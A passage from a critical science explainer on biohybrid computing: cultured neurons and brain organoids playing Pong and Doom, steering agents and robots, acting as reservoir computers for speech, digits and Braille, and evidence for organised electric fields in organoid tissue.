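where *p*(*s*) is the probability of that input according to the model. An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6. A system usually cannot calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce another quantity, the variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. It can do so by improving its predictions or by acting so that its input becomes more predictable. No model can predict random pulses, so on this theory the cells' only remedy is to stop missing the ball.

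### What the cultures achieved

Each session lasted 20 minutes. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes with the rest, using the average number of hits per rally.

| Player | Sessions | Hits per rally, first 5 minutes | Hits per rally, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Chip with fluid but no cells | 80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
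| Simulated paddle moved by random noise | 38 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Neurons that moved the paddle but received no signals | 42 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Only the neurons that received signals improved significantly. The human cultures' average score rose by 68 per cent and the mouse cultures' by 31 per cent, but the human cultures started well below the empty chip, and about half of their gain just closed that gap. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells may at first have controlled the paddle badly or explored. In the later period, the human cultures scored 29 per cent more than the empty chip and the mouse cultures 17 per cent more. These differences were 0.83 and 0.55 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call large and medium.

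In absolute terms, the cultures remained poor players, returning the ball about once per rally. The human cultures missed 48 per cent of serves, compared with 53 per cent for the empty chip.

The statistics also overstate the certainty of the result. The 239 sessions with stimulated neurons came from only 20 cultures, but the main tests treated every session as independent. Sessions with the same culture are probably more alike than sessions with different cultures, so the *p*-values, some below 10⁻¹⁸, are too small.

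Further controls support the result. Kidney-derived cells that produce no electrical signals did not learn. The paddle driven by noise moved the most but scored no better than the other controls, so more movement alone did not help.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual pulses after hits and misses. For a second group, Kagan and colleagues replaced the pulses with silence, after which the ball restarted in a random direction. For the third, the ball kept bouncing after a miss, and the cells received its position but no feedback. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over the session. Those with silence did slightly better later in the session than those with no feedback.

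Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to learn the game again in each session.

### Other explanations for the improvement

The controls make it unlikely that the score rose because of a fault in the electronics, but they do not show why the cells improved. Kagan and colleagues describe a mechanism that does not require prediction. Rapid firing tends to strengthen synapses, so the burst after a hit could have reinforced whichever connections had just been active, while the random pulses after a miss could have disrupted them. They suggest that this might be how the free energy principle works in a culture, but the mechanism could equally explain the improvement on its own.

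Telling these accounts apart would require an experiment that changes only how predictable the feedback is. In DishBrain, the pulses after a miss were also twice as strong as those after a hit, came at a twentieth of the rate and continued for forty times as long. Any of these differences could have affected the synapses.

Kagan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the cells' firing, or how unpredictable it was, as a stand-in for surprise. Entropy rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted, but it rose even more after silence, which produced less learning. They describe these findings as supportive but not conclusive.

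The most important missing control would give a culture feedback recorded from another culture's game. It would receive the same bursts, random pulses and pauses, but they would be unrelated to its own play. If it still improved, the stimulation would have put the cells into a state that happened to suit Pong. There is some reason to suspect this, because the activity of the "up" and "down" regions became less correlated during the first five minutes of play, after which the correlation levelled off. The paddle's movement depends on the difference in activity between the two regions, so a less synchronised culture may play better without having learned.

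The cultures without feedback are only partial evidence against this explanation. They received the ball's signals and did not improve, but they did not receive the bursts or the random pulses. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that stimulation patterns differed between their conditions and propose testing stimulation that is independent of the game.

The DishBrain paper also describes its work as the first to establish goal-directed behaviour of this kind in a dish, but it cites a 2008 paper by Bakkum, Chao and Potter on an "embodied cortical network in a goal-directed learning task". DishBrain has a stronger claim to novelty in its scale and its use of human neurons.

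### Comparison with algorithms, and a test with organoids

In deep reinforcement learning, an artificial neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. These programs can become far better at Pong than any neuron culture, but they often need a lot of practice. In 2025, Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues, several of them connected with Cortical Labs, compared the sample efficiency of the two, meaning how much each improves for a given amount of experience. The cultures did better when the algorithms were limited to about as much play as a culture gets in a session.

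This advantage is per game and may not hold in practice, because a culture has to play in real time while a computer can simulate thousands of games in the same period. The comparison would matter most for a machine that has to learn in the physical world, where experience is slow or costly to collect.

Kagan works for Cortical Labs and owns shares in it, so evidence from other laboratories is valuable. In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids* (2026), Ash Robbins and colleagues, many of them at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested organoids grown from mouse stem cells. The task was cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart must keep moving to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The organoid's activity moved the cart, and the researchers trained the organoid by sending high-frequency pulses to selected neurons.

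A reinforcement-learning algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate, based on the results of its earlier choices. Most organoids performed better with training pulses chosen this way than with random pulses or none. The comparison with random pulses is close to the control that DishBrain lacked, because both groups received training pulses but only one received pulses selected for their effect on performance. However, the algorithm was also learning, so part of the improvement may have come from it finding pulses that pushed the tissue into a useful state.

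### The CL1

DishBrain needed a research laboratory, a commercial recording system and custom software. The CL1 puts the electrodes, life support and software for detecting spikes into one machine. Customers can also use the machines remotely through Cortical Labs' Cortical Cloud service, so a programmer can work with living neurons without knowing how to grow them.

The CL1's chip has far fewer electrodes than DishBrain's. The company's best-known demonstration of the machine also used fewer cells, about 200,000, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*.

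### Who is playing Doom?

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of that demonstration, in which human neurons on a CL1 played Doom, a 1993 game whose player moves through corridors and shoots enemies. The character wandered, fired and died often. In the video, Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs says the neurons play "a lot like a beginner" (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*).

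The independent researcher Sean Cole built the system at a hackathon that Cortical Labs organised with Stanford University. Writing as SeanCole02, he describes it in *doom-neuron*, the documentation for his code. An artificial neural network, the encoder, receives the screen image and the distances to nearby walls. It determines which electrodes to pulse, how fast and how strongly. The CL1 delivers the pulses and counts the spikes that follow, and a decoder on another computer converts the counts into movements and shots.

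A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains this software during play. The algorithm cannot calculate how a small change in a pulse will alter the spikes, so the encoder tries different patterns. If a pattern leads to a better result than expected, the algorithm makes it more likely. The cells also receive feedback pulses after good and bad outcomes, and surprising outcomes can make these pulses stronger. DishBrain's software did not learn, but here the encoder, the decoder and the cells can all change at once, so a rising score does not show which of them learned.

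Cole warns that an optional decoder with an extra layer "tends to start becoming a policy head", the part of a reinforcement learning network that chooses the actions. He adds that the problem may have come from the random spikes of a simulator he used for testing. Buntz takes the warning to mean that the software may be learning to work around the neurons, but the system in the video had a simpler decoder.

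That decoder multiplies each spike count by a weight and adds up the results. If *n*ᵢ is the count from electrode group *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its weight for a particular action, the score for that action is

*w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + … .

The formula has no constant term, so the decoder cannot favour an action when there are no spikes. The decoder also receives no image of the screen, so any information about the game has to reach it through the spike counts.

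Cole's code includes two ablation modes, which disable part of the system to test what it contributes. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, one mode replaces every spike count with zero and the other replaces each with a random number between 0 and 1. Cole reports that both resulted in "zero learning" but gives no scores. The Mintlify page has a table of results for each mode, but these are expected results, not measurements. Buntz writes that the game still plays with random or zero values, which is compatible with Cole's statement because a game can run without the player improving.

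Even with full results, these tests could only show that information passes through the cells. Suppose an engineer replaced the neurons with a simple circuit that always produced the same spike counts for the same pulses. The encoder could learn which pulses make the decoder turn left, and the score would rise. Replacing the circuit's output with zeros or random numbers would destroy the performance, although the circuit had learned nothing. A better test would compare the neurons with such a circuit.

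Cole's more relevant argument is that the rewards still improved when he froze the encoder's weights during testing, which he attributes to changes in the cells. But the decoder's weights can also change under the default settings, and he does not say whether he froze them too. Scientific American reports that the system with neurons beat the learning algorithm alone, but again gives no scores. The meaning of that comparison depends on what replaced the neurons. An algorithm that receives random numbers instead of spikes gets no information about the game, so it would be much easier to beat than one connected directly to the screen.

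### A navigation task with fixed software

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of measurements that are missing for Doom. The researchers, from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, used CL1 units to guide a simulated agent to food on a six-by-six grid. An artificial sense of smell indicated whether the scent was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The agent could turn left, move forward or turn right.

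The encoder turned each of the three signals into a pulse rate. With a range of 4 to 40 pulses a second, for example, "left" was 4, "ahead" was 22 and "right or behind" was 40. Electrodes in the middle of the chip all delivered the same pulses. The decoder then compared the spikes in three outer regions, equally far from the middle, and selected the action assigned to the most active one. To play well, the cells had to fire more in different regions depending on the pulse rate. After each move, the cells received either regular bursts or random pulses, much as in DishBrain. The encoder, decoder and feedback rule stayed fixed during each trial.

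To find settings that worked, Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of pulse strength, rate and timing on 26 cultures, for more than 4,000 hours in total. They narrowed these to 64 and then to 12 that consistently did better than the baselines. In the main test of learning, the agent played five episodes of 30 moves, with two minutes of rest between episodes.

The table gives the share of moves on which the agent's action matched the scent signal. Random choice would give 0.33.

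| Condition | First episode | Fifth episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Same recordings, decoder regions shuffled | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Worst 1% of settings | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Chip without cells | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The empty chip's failure shows that the electronics could not solve the task alone. But the empty chip is an easy baseline to beat, since it scored far below chance, probably because the decoder had almost no spikes to count. Shuffling the decoder's regions is a more demanding test, because it keeps the cells' activity and changes only how that activity is decoded.

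With the best settings, the score fell to 0.33 in the second episode, was still no higher than at the start in the fourth, and then jumped in the fifth. Zhou and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects carried over from earlier stimulation.

The result is also harder to interpret because the researchers took the best and worst settings from opposite ends of the same ranking. Random drift in the cultures' behaviour could produce the pattern in the table. Cultures that drifted towards the right actions would tend to finish at the top with rising scores, and those that drifted away would tend to finish at the bottom with falling scores. Averaging over several cultures makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The shuffled decoder does not solve the problem, because the researchers had selected those recordings for their success with the correct decoder.

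The best evidence against this objection is that Zhou and colleagues found learning again when they applied the successful settings to different cultures in different sessions. Random drift would not be expected to repeat. But they did not run the task without feedback, or with feedback unrelated to the agent's moves, so the cells may have changed because of repeated stimulation in general rather than the consequences of their actions.

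Zhou and colleagues also compared the cultures with a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement-learning program that estimates the value of each possible action. With the same number of moves, the cultures received 1.18 times as much reward as the program in one long episode and 1.25 times as much in the five short ones. The program needed at least four times as many episodes to match them. Its reward levelled off at about 75 per cent of the maximum in training of up to 1,000 episodes.

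The researchers tested about 9,500 settings for the program, which made the comparison fairer, but they let it learn from each move only once. Many such programs store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly. The task is also easy enough to solve with a short list of rules, such as "turn left when the scent is on the left". The result is therefore evidence that the cultures learned one small problem quickly, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work with richer input.

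### Robot dogs

In October 2026 Cortical Labs showed neurons steering a four-legged robot towards a target on a simple map. The system translated the activity of a small group of neurons into the robot's movements and used electrical feedback to guide it there, according to *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026). Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs told Nield that robots already walk and run well but have trouble deciding where and when to act. He called the robot "a simple demonstration" of how the laboratory work could apply in the real world. The paper Nield cites is the one on virtual navigation, so its controls did not directly test the robot.

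The same month, Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a system of fifteen linked CL1 units, as WATTBA reports in *Gekweekte menselijke zenuwcellen op een chip sturen een robothond naar een doel* (2026). HIVE also guided an agent across a grid, and the linked units did better than a single one.

Steering a robot is weak evidence of learning, as an earlier robot dog shows. WATTBA describes an experiment from August 2025 in which researchers at the University of California San Diego connected a robot dog to a brain organoid. When the robot detected an obstacle, the organoid received a stimulus, and its response made the robot turn within 50 milliseconds. Turning this way requires only tissue that responds reliably when stimulated. The Cortical Labs dog had to reach a target, which is harder than turning away from an obstacle, but a fixed response to each direction signal could be enough to reach it.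 To show that the neurons learned to steer, an experimenter would have to start with cells that steer badly and measure whether they improve only when the feedback depends on where the robot goes.

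## Brain organoids and cultures as reservoir computers

In DishBrain, the decoder stayed fixed and the neurons were supposed to change until they played better. Reservoir computing instead trains only the decoder. An input disturbs a complex system, such as a culture of neurons, and a simple program learns to read the answer from the system's response. Engineers first used the method with artificial networks, mainly for signals that unfold over time, such as speech.

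### An untrained reservoir and a trained readout

The state of a reservoir at time *t* is a list of numbers, **x**(*t*), such as the activity of each of its units. The next state depends on the current state and the current input **u**(*t*):

**x**(*t* + 1) = *f*(**x**(*t*), **u**(*t*)).

Training does not touch the rule *f*. The output is a weighted sum of the state,

**y**(*t*) = *W***x**(*t*),

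and training changes only the weights in *W*. A common method is ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise the squared error on a set of examples plus a penalty for large weights. One calculation gives the answer, whereas a deep network needs many rounds of small corrections.

A useful reservoir has to separate its inputs, which means that inputs requiring different answers leave it in different states. It also needs a fading memory, in which recent inputs affect the state and the effect of older ones dies away. In a reservoir with a single unit that follows *x*(*t* + 1) = 0.5*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), each input's contribution halves at every step and is below a thousandth of its original size after ten. If old inputs never faded, the same word spoken twice could leave the reservoir in two unrelated states.

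A reservoir helps because a linear readout working directly on the inputs cannot do some simple tasks, such as detecting whether the latest input, *a*, differs from the one before it, *b*. Suppose each input is 0 or 1. The readout computes a score, *w*₀ + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, and compares it with a threshold. The scores for the two cases in which the inputs are the same (0,0 and 1,1) add up to 2*w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂, and so do the scores for the two cases in which they differ. No choice of weights can therefore put both "different" scores above the threshold and both "same" scores below it.

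Now send the inputs through a reservoir with three units. One holds the latest input, another holds the input before it, and the last, *c*, is active only if both were 1. The readout

*y* = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

gives 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The task has become linear because the reservoir supplied a memory and a nonlinear combination, and training only has to find the weights 1, 1 and −2. In living tissue, a neuron that fires only when a second pulse arrives before the effect of the first has faded could do the job of *c*.

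### Tissue in the reservoir's place

Researchers who use living tissue as a reservoir don't write down *f*. The input is a pattern of pulses across several electrodes over time, and the state is usually the number of spikes at each electrode during a short window. *f* includes the membranes, the synapses and any effect of the tissue's electric field on its cells, whether or not the researchers understand them.

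Plasticity, which closed-loop training relies on, is a drawback in reservoir computing. The readout is trained on the culture's responses, so it becomes less accurate if the culture later responds differently to the same input.

A high score does not by itself show that the tissue did anything useful, because the encoding and the readout also contribute to it. *Role of non-linear data processing on speech recognition task* (2019) shows this for speech recognition. Before sound reaches a reservoir, software usually converts it into a map of frequencies, and this conversion can account for much of the recognition. The paper therefore measures how much the reservoir adds to the score that a readout achieves on the converted sound alone. It makes sense to test living reservoirs the same way, to compare them with an artificial reservoir, and to repeat the tests on other days and with other tissue.

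### Brainoware

In 2023 Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues introduced Brainoware, a human brain organoid on a dense electrode array. Its best-known task was to identify which of eight men was speaking, using 240 recordings of Japanese vowels. Software converted the acoustic features of each recording into pulses of different strengths at different electrodes, and a logistic regression identified the speaker from the organoid's firing rates.

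Training raised the accuracy from about 51 to 78 per cent, according to the review *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent. The training was unsupervised, so the organoid received the signals repeatedly over two days without feedback on its answers. When Cai and colleagues blocked synaptic plasticity with a drug, the organoids did not improve.

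This control suggests that the gain came from changes in the tissue. The acoustic conversion cannot explain the gain, because it was the same before and after training. It could still explain much of the system's initial score of 51 per cent, but measuring how much would require training a readout on the acoustic features alone.

The organoid's other task was to predict the Hénon map, a simple equation that produces a chaotic series of numbers:

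*x*ₙ₊₁ = 1 − 1.4*x*ₙ² + 0.3*x*ₙ₋₁.

A linear readout of the last two values cannot produce the squared term, so this task, like the example with three units, tests for a nonlinear combination and some memory. Another review, *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, gives Brainoware's regression score as 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

Brainoware was not a reservoir in the strict sense, because its tissue changed with training. Flat cultures can also change with training. *Repetitive training enhances the pattern recognition capability of cultured neural networks* reports that accuracy rose gradually with repeated stimulation as the structure of the network changed. Artificial reservoirs can also improve without labels. *P-CRITICAL* (2020) describes a rule that automatically adjusts the connections of an artificial spiking reservoir, which raised its accuracy on spoken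 digits by an average of about 17 per cent.

Living reservoirs also vary widely. *Biological neurons act as generalization filters in reservoir computing* (2022) tested small cultured networks on speech. Most were more than 80 per cent accurate, but accuracy ranged from 17 to 100 per cent. A network's memory capacity did not predict its accuracy, but its modularity (how far it was divided into clusters) was more informative. Five of the six most modular networks scored 100 per cent.

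The same study provides some of the best evidence that tissue can improve on a readout alone. The researchers trained the readout on some speakers and tested it on others. A linear readout working directly on the input patterns failed on the new speakers, but with the tissue in between, accuracy still averaged 64 per cent across 16 networks. The cells apparently responded similarly to different voices saying the same thing, though an artificial reservoir might do this as well.

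### Digits and images

In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*, Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026) used flat cultures of mouse neurons on a chip with 4,096 electrodes. They presented each image by pulsing electrodes in its shape, then counted the spikes at the other electrodes, excluding those in a square around the stimulated area. A single-layer perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers, took the counts as input. For comparison, the researchers simulated a reservoir with 4,096 units and added noise based on the culture's spontaneous activity.

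| Task | Living reservoir (% correct) | Artificial reservoir (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Four single points | 98 | 82 |
| Bars at four angles | 92 | 98 |
| Ten digits in the style of a digital clock | 71 | Similar |
| Ten handwritten digits | About 35 | Similar for several digits |

Ciampi and colleagues attribute the result for single points to the way they added noise, which could erase a one-point input. They do not treat the result as a real advantage for the tissue.

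In the first three tasks, every class was a single fixed pattern that the researchers repeated more than 20 times, so the readout only had to recognise patterns it had been trained on. A linear readout connected directly to the stimulation pattern would make no mistakes, because ten different patterns of "on" and "off" are always linearly separable. The tissue could therefore only lose information, and the 71 per cent indicates how much remained despite the noise of the cells.

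Handwritten digits are a better test because every image is different. Ciampi and colleagues used 200 images from MNIST, a standard collection, and guessing gave about 9 per cent accuracy. The artificial reservoir in *P-CRITICAL* reached 95 per cent on a version of MNIST, but the results are not directly comparable because Ciampi and colleagues used so few images. A fairer baseline would be a linear readout trained on the same 200 images, reduced to the same resolution.

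For the clock digits, accuracy was highest when the readout counted spikes for only 5 milliseconds after the pulse, and it fell as the window grew. Ciampi and colleagues note that 5 milliseconds is roughly the time of a single synaptic transmission. Later activity, which had circulated among the neurons, made the digits harder to identify, even though in theory this circulation makes a reservoir useful by combining inputs. For handwritten digits, which involved more electrodes, the best window was 10 milliseconds. The researchers waited ten seconds between stimuli to let the culture settle, so these tasks did not test its memory.

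A window that starts with the pulse can include the disturbance the pulse causes, so Ciampi and colleagues removed signals that were too large or too wide to be spikes. The same group's earlier paper, *From Neural Activity to Computation* (Iannello, Ciampi and colleagues, 2025), reported a score of about 75 per cent for the clock digits. The group attributes the later, lower score to stricter removal of these disturbances. Part of the original score may therefore have come from the electronics, although a stricter filter can also remove real spikes. The two papers appear to analyse the same recordings, so the second is not an independent replication.

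The biggest practical problem was drift. A readout trained on the first day recognised 46 per cent of the clock digits on the second day and 37 per cent on the third. When the researchers trained a new readout each day, accuracy stayed between 69 and 73 per cent. The cultures therefore still separated the patterns about equally well, but their responses to each digit changed.

### Slowing the drift with chaos control

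Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with Living Neurons*, found that a readout can go out of date within hours. They added a light-sensitive protein to mouse motor neurons so they could send inputs as flashes of light and record the response electrically, which largely avoids the disturbance from electrical pulses. Each of the ten input patterns had a different number of flashes, from one to ten, within 0.9 seconds. They measured firing rates after the pattern had ended, so the cells had to retain some trace of it.

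Cultures prepared in the same way behaved very differently. From more than 500 recordings of spontaneous activity, Kim and colleagues sorted them into four types:

- **Type A (7 per cent)** fired without coordination and performed poorly.
- **Type B (32 per cent)** produced bursts about ten seconds apart, too slow for patterns lasting one second.
- **Type C (44 per cent)** produced bursts about a second apart, with single spikes between them, and performed best.
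- **Type D (17 per cent)** produced very regular bursts with little activity in between and came a close second.

The researchers trained each readout for an hour on 3,600 patterns and then tested it, unchanged, for 12 hours. Early on, type C cultures averaged about 80 per cent accuracy and the best individual cultures approached 95 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy began to fall after about two hours, and by four hours the responses to different patterns overlapped.

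To slow this decline, Kim and colleagues used an idea from the study of chaotic systems, that a weak, regular push can steady a system without overriding its own behaviour. They added a background light, a tenth as intense as the input, that brightened and dimmed once a second. The cultures' bursts synchronised with this light, so each pattern arrived at a more predictable point in the cells' own rhythm.

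With the background light, accuracy stayed above 60 per cent for about six hours, roughly 3.5 times as long as without it. Five hours after training, accuracy was about 2.5 times as high with the light as without it. The improvement of about 300 per cent that the paper reports refers to this slower decline, since a peak accuracy of 80 per cent could not triple. After six hours the cells gradually stopped responding to rapid flashes, and the background light no longer helped. These results cover types C and D, which together made up 61 per cent of the cultures.

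Kim and colleagues also moved a trained readout from one culture to another of the same type. They gave the new culture a small number of inputs, calculated how its activity mapped onto that of the old culture, and adjusted the readout to match. Within about ten minutes, the transferred readout beat the best score the new culture reached with a readout trained from scratch. The researchers call this "knowledge transplant", but only the readout's weights are transferred.

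The task is trivial for a computer, because a single unit that adds up the flashes would solve it without error. The study is valuable because it tested hundreds of cultures, which makes its findings about variation and drift more dependable than those from a few selected cultures.

### Encodings on the CL1

Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, combined a trained readout with feedback to the cells. They used a CL1 to tell handwritten zeros from ones, after shrinking each image to 16 pixels, one for each input electrode. They first trained a decoder on the culture's responses without feedback, then froze it and, after each answer, gave the cells feedback much like DishBrain's.

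The researchers compared four ways of turning a pixel's brightness into pulses. Rate encoding made the pulses more frequent for stronger inputs, and burst encoding changed the spacing of pulses within a short burst. Of the other two methods, one varied how early the pulse came and the other varied where it fell within a repeating cycle. Burst encoding did best, with 91.9 per cent correct before feedback and 95.6 per cent with it. The best result for rate encoding fell from 85.9 per cent without feedback to 62.1 per cent with it under the same decoder, and the last two methods ended close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

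These are the best sessions from a single culture, and burst encoding had 55 sessions while no other combination of encoding and decoder had more than seven. The best of 55 sessions will usually beat the best of two even if the methods are equally good. However, the best score came from a group of only four sessions with carefully selected electrodes, so the number of sessions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The choice of electrodes may matter more. In 39 burst sessions that used drifting or overly dominant electrodes, accuracy with feedback was at most 83.3 per cent.

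Schottlender and colleagues suggest that the feedback works only with an encoding that suits the cells. But drift could also explain the fall in the other scores. Each session with feedback lasted about three hours, and Kim and colleagues' readouts began to fail within that time without any feedback. If the feedback did change the cells, it may have worsened the frozen decoder's performance. Sessions of the same length without feedback would help separate these explanations.

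Zeros and ones are also among the easiest digits to tell apart. A zero is usually empty in the middle and a one is not, so the central pixels should be enough to distinguish most images. With four kinds of digit, accuracy fell to 50.6 per cent, about twice what guessing would achieve.

### Reading Braille with three organoids

In *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) slid a robotic touch sensor over each of the 26 Braille letters ten times at each of five depths, which gave 1,300 recordings. The study, which appeared in a journal in October 2026, includes a comparison that most work in this area lacks.

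Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid on FinalSpark's platform. For each region, it measured how much activity there was, how long it lasted, when it peaked and how much it varied. These four measurements set the number, length, timing and strength of the pulses. The researchers counted spikes at the eight electrodes for half a second, excluding the first 10 milliseconds to avoid disturbance from the pulses. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws the boundary between classes where the gap is widest, then identified the letter.

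Accuracy averaged 61 per cent with single organoids, compared with just under 4 per cent for guessing. The classifier reached 83 per cent when it used all 24 spike counts from three organoids that received the same pulses. But it also scored 82 per cent when Liu and colleagues gave it the stimulation pattern directly, without any organoid. A single organoid therefore lost much of the information in its input, and combining three recovered it.

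Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids make the system more robust. To test this, they disturbed half of the classifier's input channels. The table gives the percentage of letters the classifier identified correctly.

| Disturbance | Stimulation pattern alone | Three organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 83 |
| Gaussian noise | 55 | 83 |
| Uniform noise | 67 | 82 |
| Missing values | 59 | 72 |
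| Outliers | 65 | 68 |

The organoids did better in every case, but the researchers added the noise to the spike counts, after the signal had left the tissue. The test therefore shows that the organoids' output still contains enough information when part of it is damaged, not that organoids can clean up a noisy signal from a touch sensor. The output is robust because activity spreads through an organoid, so every electrode carries some information about several regions of the sensor, and three organoids provide three versions of it. In the stimulation pattern, each channel describes only one region, so damage to the channel destroys the information about that region. A random mathematical mixing of the input, copied three times, might be just as robust, so the natural comparison would be an artificial reservoir with 24 outputs.

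It is also unclear why three organoids do better than one, as the journal's announcement, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), acknowledges. Liu told Ferreira (2026), in *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough*, that the organoids are like three people who look at the same object and notice different details. On this view, the organoids' different wiring brings out different features of the letters. But three noisy measurements are better than one even if they all measure the same thing. Stimulating one organoid three times with each letter and combining the responses would help to distinguish these explanations. If that also raised accuracy to 83 per cent, differences between the organoids would not be needed to explain the improvement.

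The experiment was open-loop, and Liu told Ferreira that it does not show that the organoids learned Braille. The classifier learned the letters from the organoids' responses. It may not still recognise them a day later, because readouts in flat cultures quickly went out of date, and this matters for any practical use.

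## Whether these machines keep the tissue's field and use it

People who say that a biohybrid computer keeps the electric field of neural tissue may mean one of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that its cells produce a field, that the field is organised across the tissue, that the field changes when the cells fire, or that this change helps with the task.

DishBrain and the CL1 record spikes, which they could not do without a field, so the field certainly exists. The other three claims are harder to establish.

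### Slow waves in organoids

The best evidence for organised fields in laboratory-grown tissue comes from organoids. Sharf, van der Molen and colleagues (2022), in *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, cut human organoids into slices half a millimetre thick and recorded from about 1,000 electrodes under each slice. They filtered the signal for the theta band (4 to 8 cycles a second). Theta waves at different places kept a steady timing relative to one another for two or three cycles, and they were strongest when many neurons fired together in a burst. The researchers also pushed a thin probe with 960 electrodes into three whole organoids and found similar waves there.

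To find out where the waves came from, Sharf and colleagues blocked the main excitatory and inhibitory receptors and then the sodium channels that neurons need to fire. The waves disappeared in all four organoids they treated, so the tissue's own activity had produced them.

Schröter, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Functional imaging of brain organoids using high-density microelectrode arrays*, found a faster rhythm, typically about 14 cycles a second, in slices from eight organoids. The rhythm appeared during bursts, which lasted about four seconds and came about once every 100 seconds, so the tissue was bursting only about 4 per cent of the time. A field that depends on many cells acting together may be just as intermittent, although stimulation during a task could trigger more bursts.

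Yokoi, Matsuda and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced neural activity mapping in brain organoids via field potential imaging*, made much finer maps using a chip with 236,880 electrodes, more than 46,000 of which picked up usable signals from a single organoid. In all three cortical organoids they mapped, rhythms of 30 to 100 cycles a second were strongest in different places from the slower rhythms. Uneven contact with the chip may partly explain this pattern, since the organoids rested on it without being anchored. But poor contact should weaken every rhythm, so it does not easily explain why some rhythms were strong where others were weak.

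The organisation depended on synapses. When Yokoi and colleagues blocked NMDA receptors, the area over which activity spread shrank to 41 per cent of its original size at the highest dose.

These maps show potentials, not the field itself. Yokoi and colleagues' frequency maps show each electrode's signal strength relative to the average, so a reader cannot calculate a field in volts per metre from them. A flat chip would also miss any change in potential with height in the organoid.

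### Why phase-locking is not enough

In four of Sharf and colleagues' organoids, an average of 28 per cent of neurons (standard deviation 14 percentage points) tended to fire at a particular point in the theta cycle. Neuroscientists call this phase-locking. About 5 per cent of neurons would pass the statistical test by chance, so the result is probably real, but it does not by itself show that the field controls when the neurons fire.

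However, the same synaptic input can produce both the wave and the spikes. Suppose excitation reaches a group of neurons every 200 milliseconds. Positive ions flow into the cells, which makes the fluid outside more negative, and a few milliseconds later many of the cells fire. Their spikes would follow the dip in potential every time, even if the dip had no effect on them. The organoid recordings fit this explanation, because the theta waves lined up with the bursts and the neurons often fired in bursts.

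Blocking the synapses with drugs cannot show which of the two explanations is right, because it removes the currents that produce most of the field. The waves would stop whether or not the field affects the cells.

Sharf and colleagues also checked that the waves at different electrodes were not just one voltage spreading passively through the fluid. Such a voltage rises and falls at exactly the same moment at each electrode, so they used a measure that ignores signals with that timing. This check supports the claim that separate groups of cells were active in a coordinated way, but does not measure how far each group's field reaches. To show that the field affects firing, the researchers would have had to change it and see whether the spikes changed too.

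### Human neurons printed one at a time

*Reproducible Human Neural Circuits Printed with Single-Cell Precision* (Striebel, Habibey and colleagues, 2025) investigates the question more directly. The researchers used a glass pipette to place single human neurons in separate wells of a silicone mould on top of a 60-electrode array. Channels 5 micrometres high guided the axons of four neurons from separate paths into a shared one, where they ran side by side. Some neurons died, so the researchers could compare circuits with one, two, three and four living cells.

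Theory predicts that ephaptic coupling will slow action potentials that travel side by side. The current that flows forward inside each axon returns through the fluid outside, and axons that fire together in a narrow space share that fluid. Their combined return currents cause a larger voltage drop in the fluid than one axon's current would alone, which leaves less voltage to bring the next stretch of each membrane to its threshold.

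Striebel and colleagues found the predicted slowing. Action potentials travelled more slowly as the number of neurons rose, and more slowly where the axons were bundled than where they ran separately. Blocking excitatory synapses or gap junctions made no significant difference. In two circuits followed for weeks, action potentials sped up as neurons died. In another, they slowed down as the axons came together between days 14 and 31, then sped up again after two of the four neurons died.

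Larger circuits also fired more synchronously. They produced bursts more often, even with excitatory synapses or gap junctions blocked. When the circuits were stimulated with 15-microampere pulses, firing increased more than in proportion to the number of neurons, even with excitatory synapses blocked. Striebel and colleagues interpret this as a lower stimulation threshold in larger circuits. But they used pulses of only one strength, so they inferred the lower threshold rather than measuring it.

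The results on synchrony and stimulation are hard to interpret because the software could not tell neurons apart, so Striebel and colleagues counted spikes at each electrode. One axon can produce spikes at several electrodes, and several axons can pass the same electrode. A channel with more axons could therefore seem more synchronous, or produce more bursts, without any neuron affecting another through its field.

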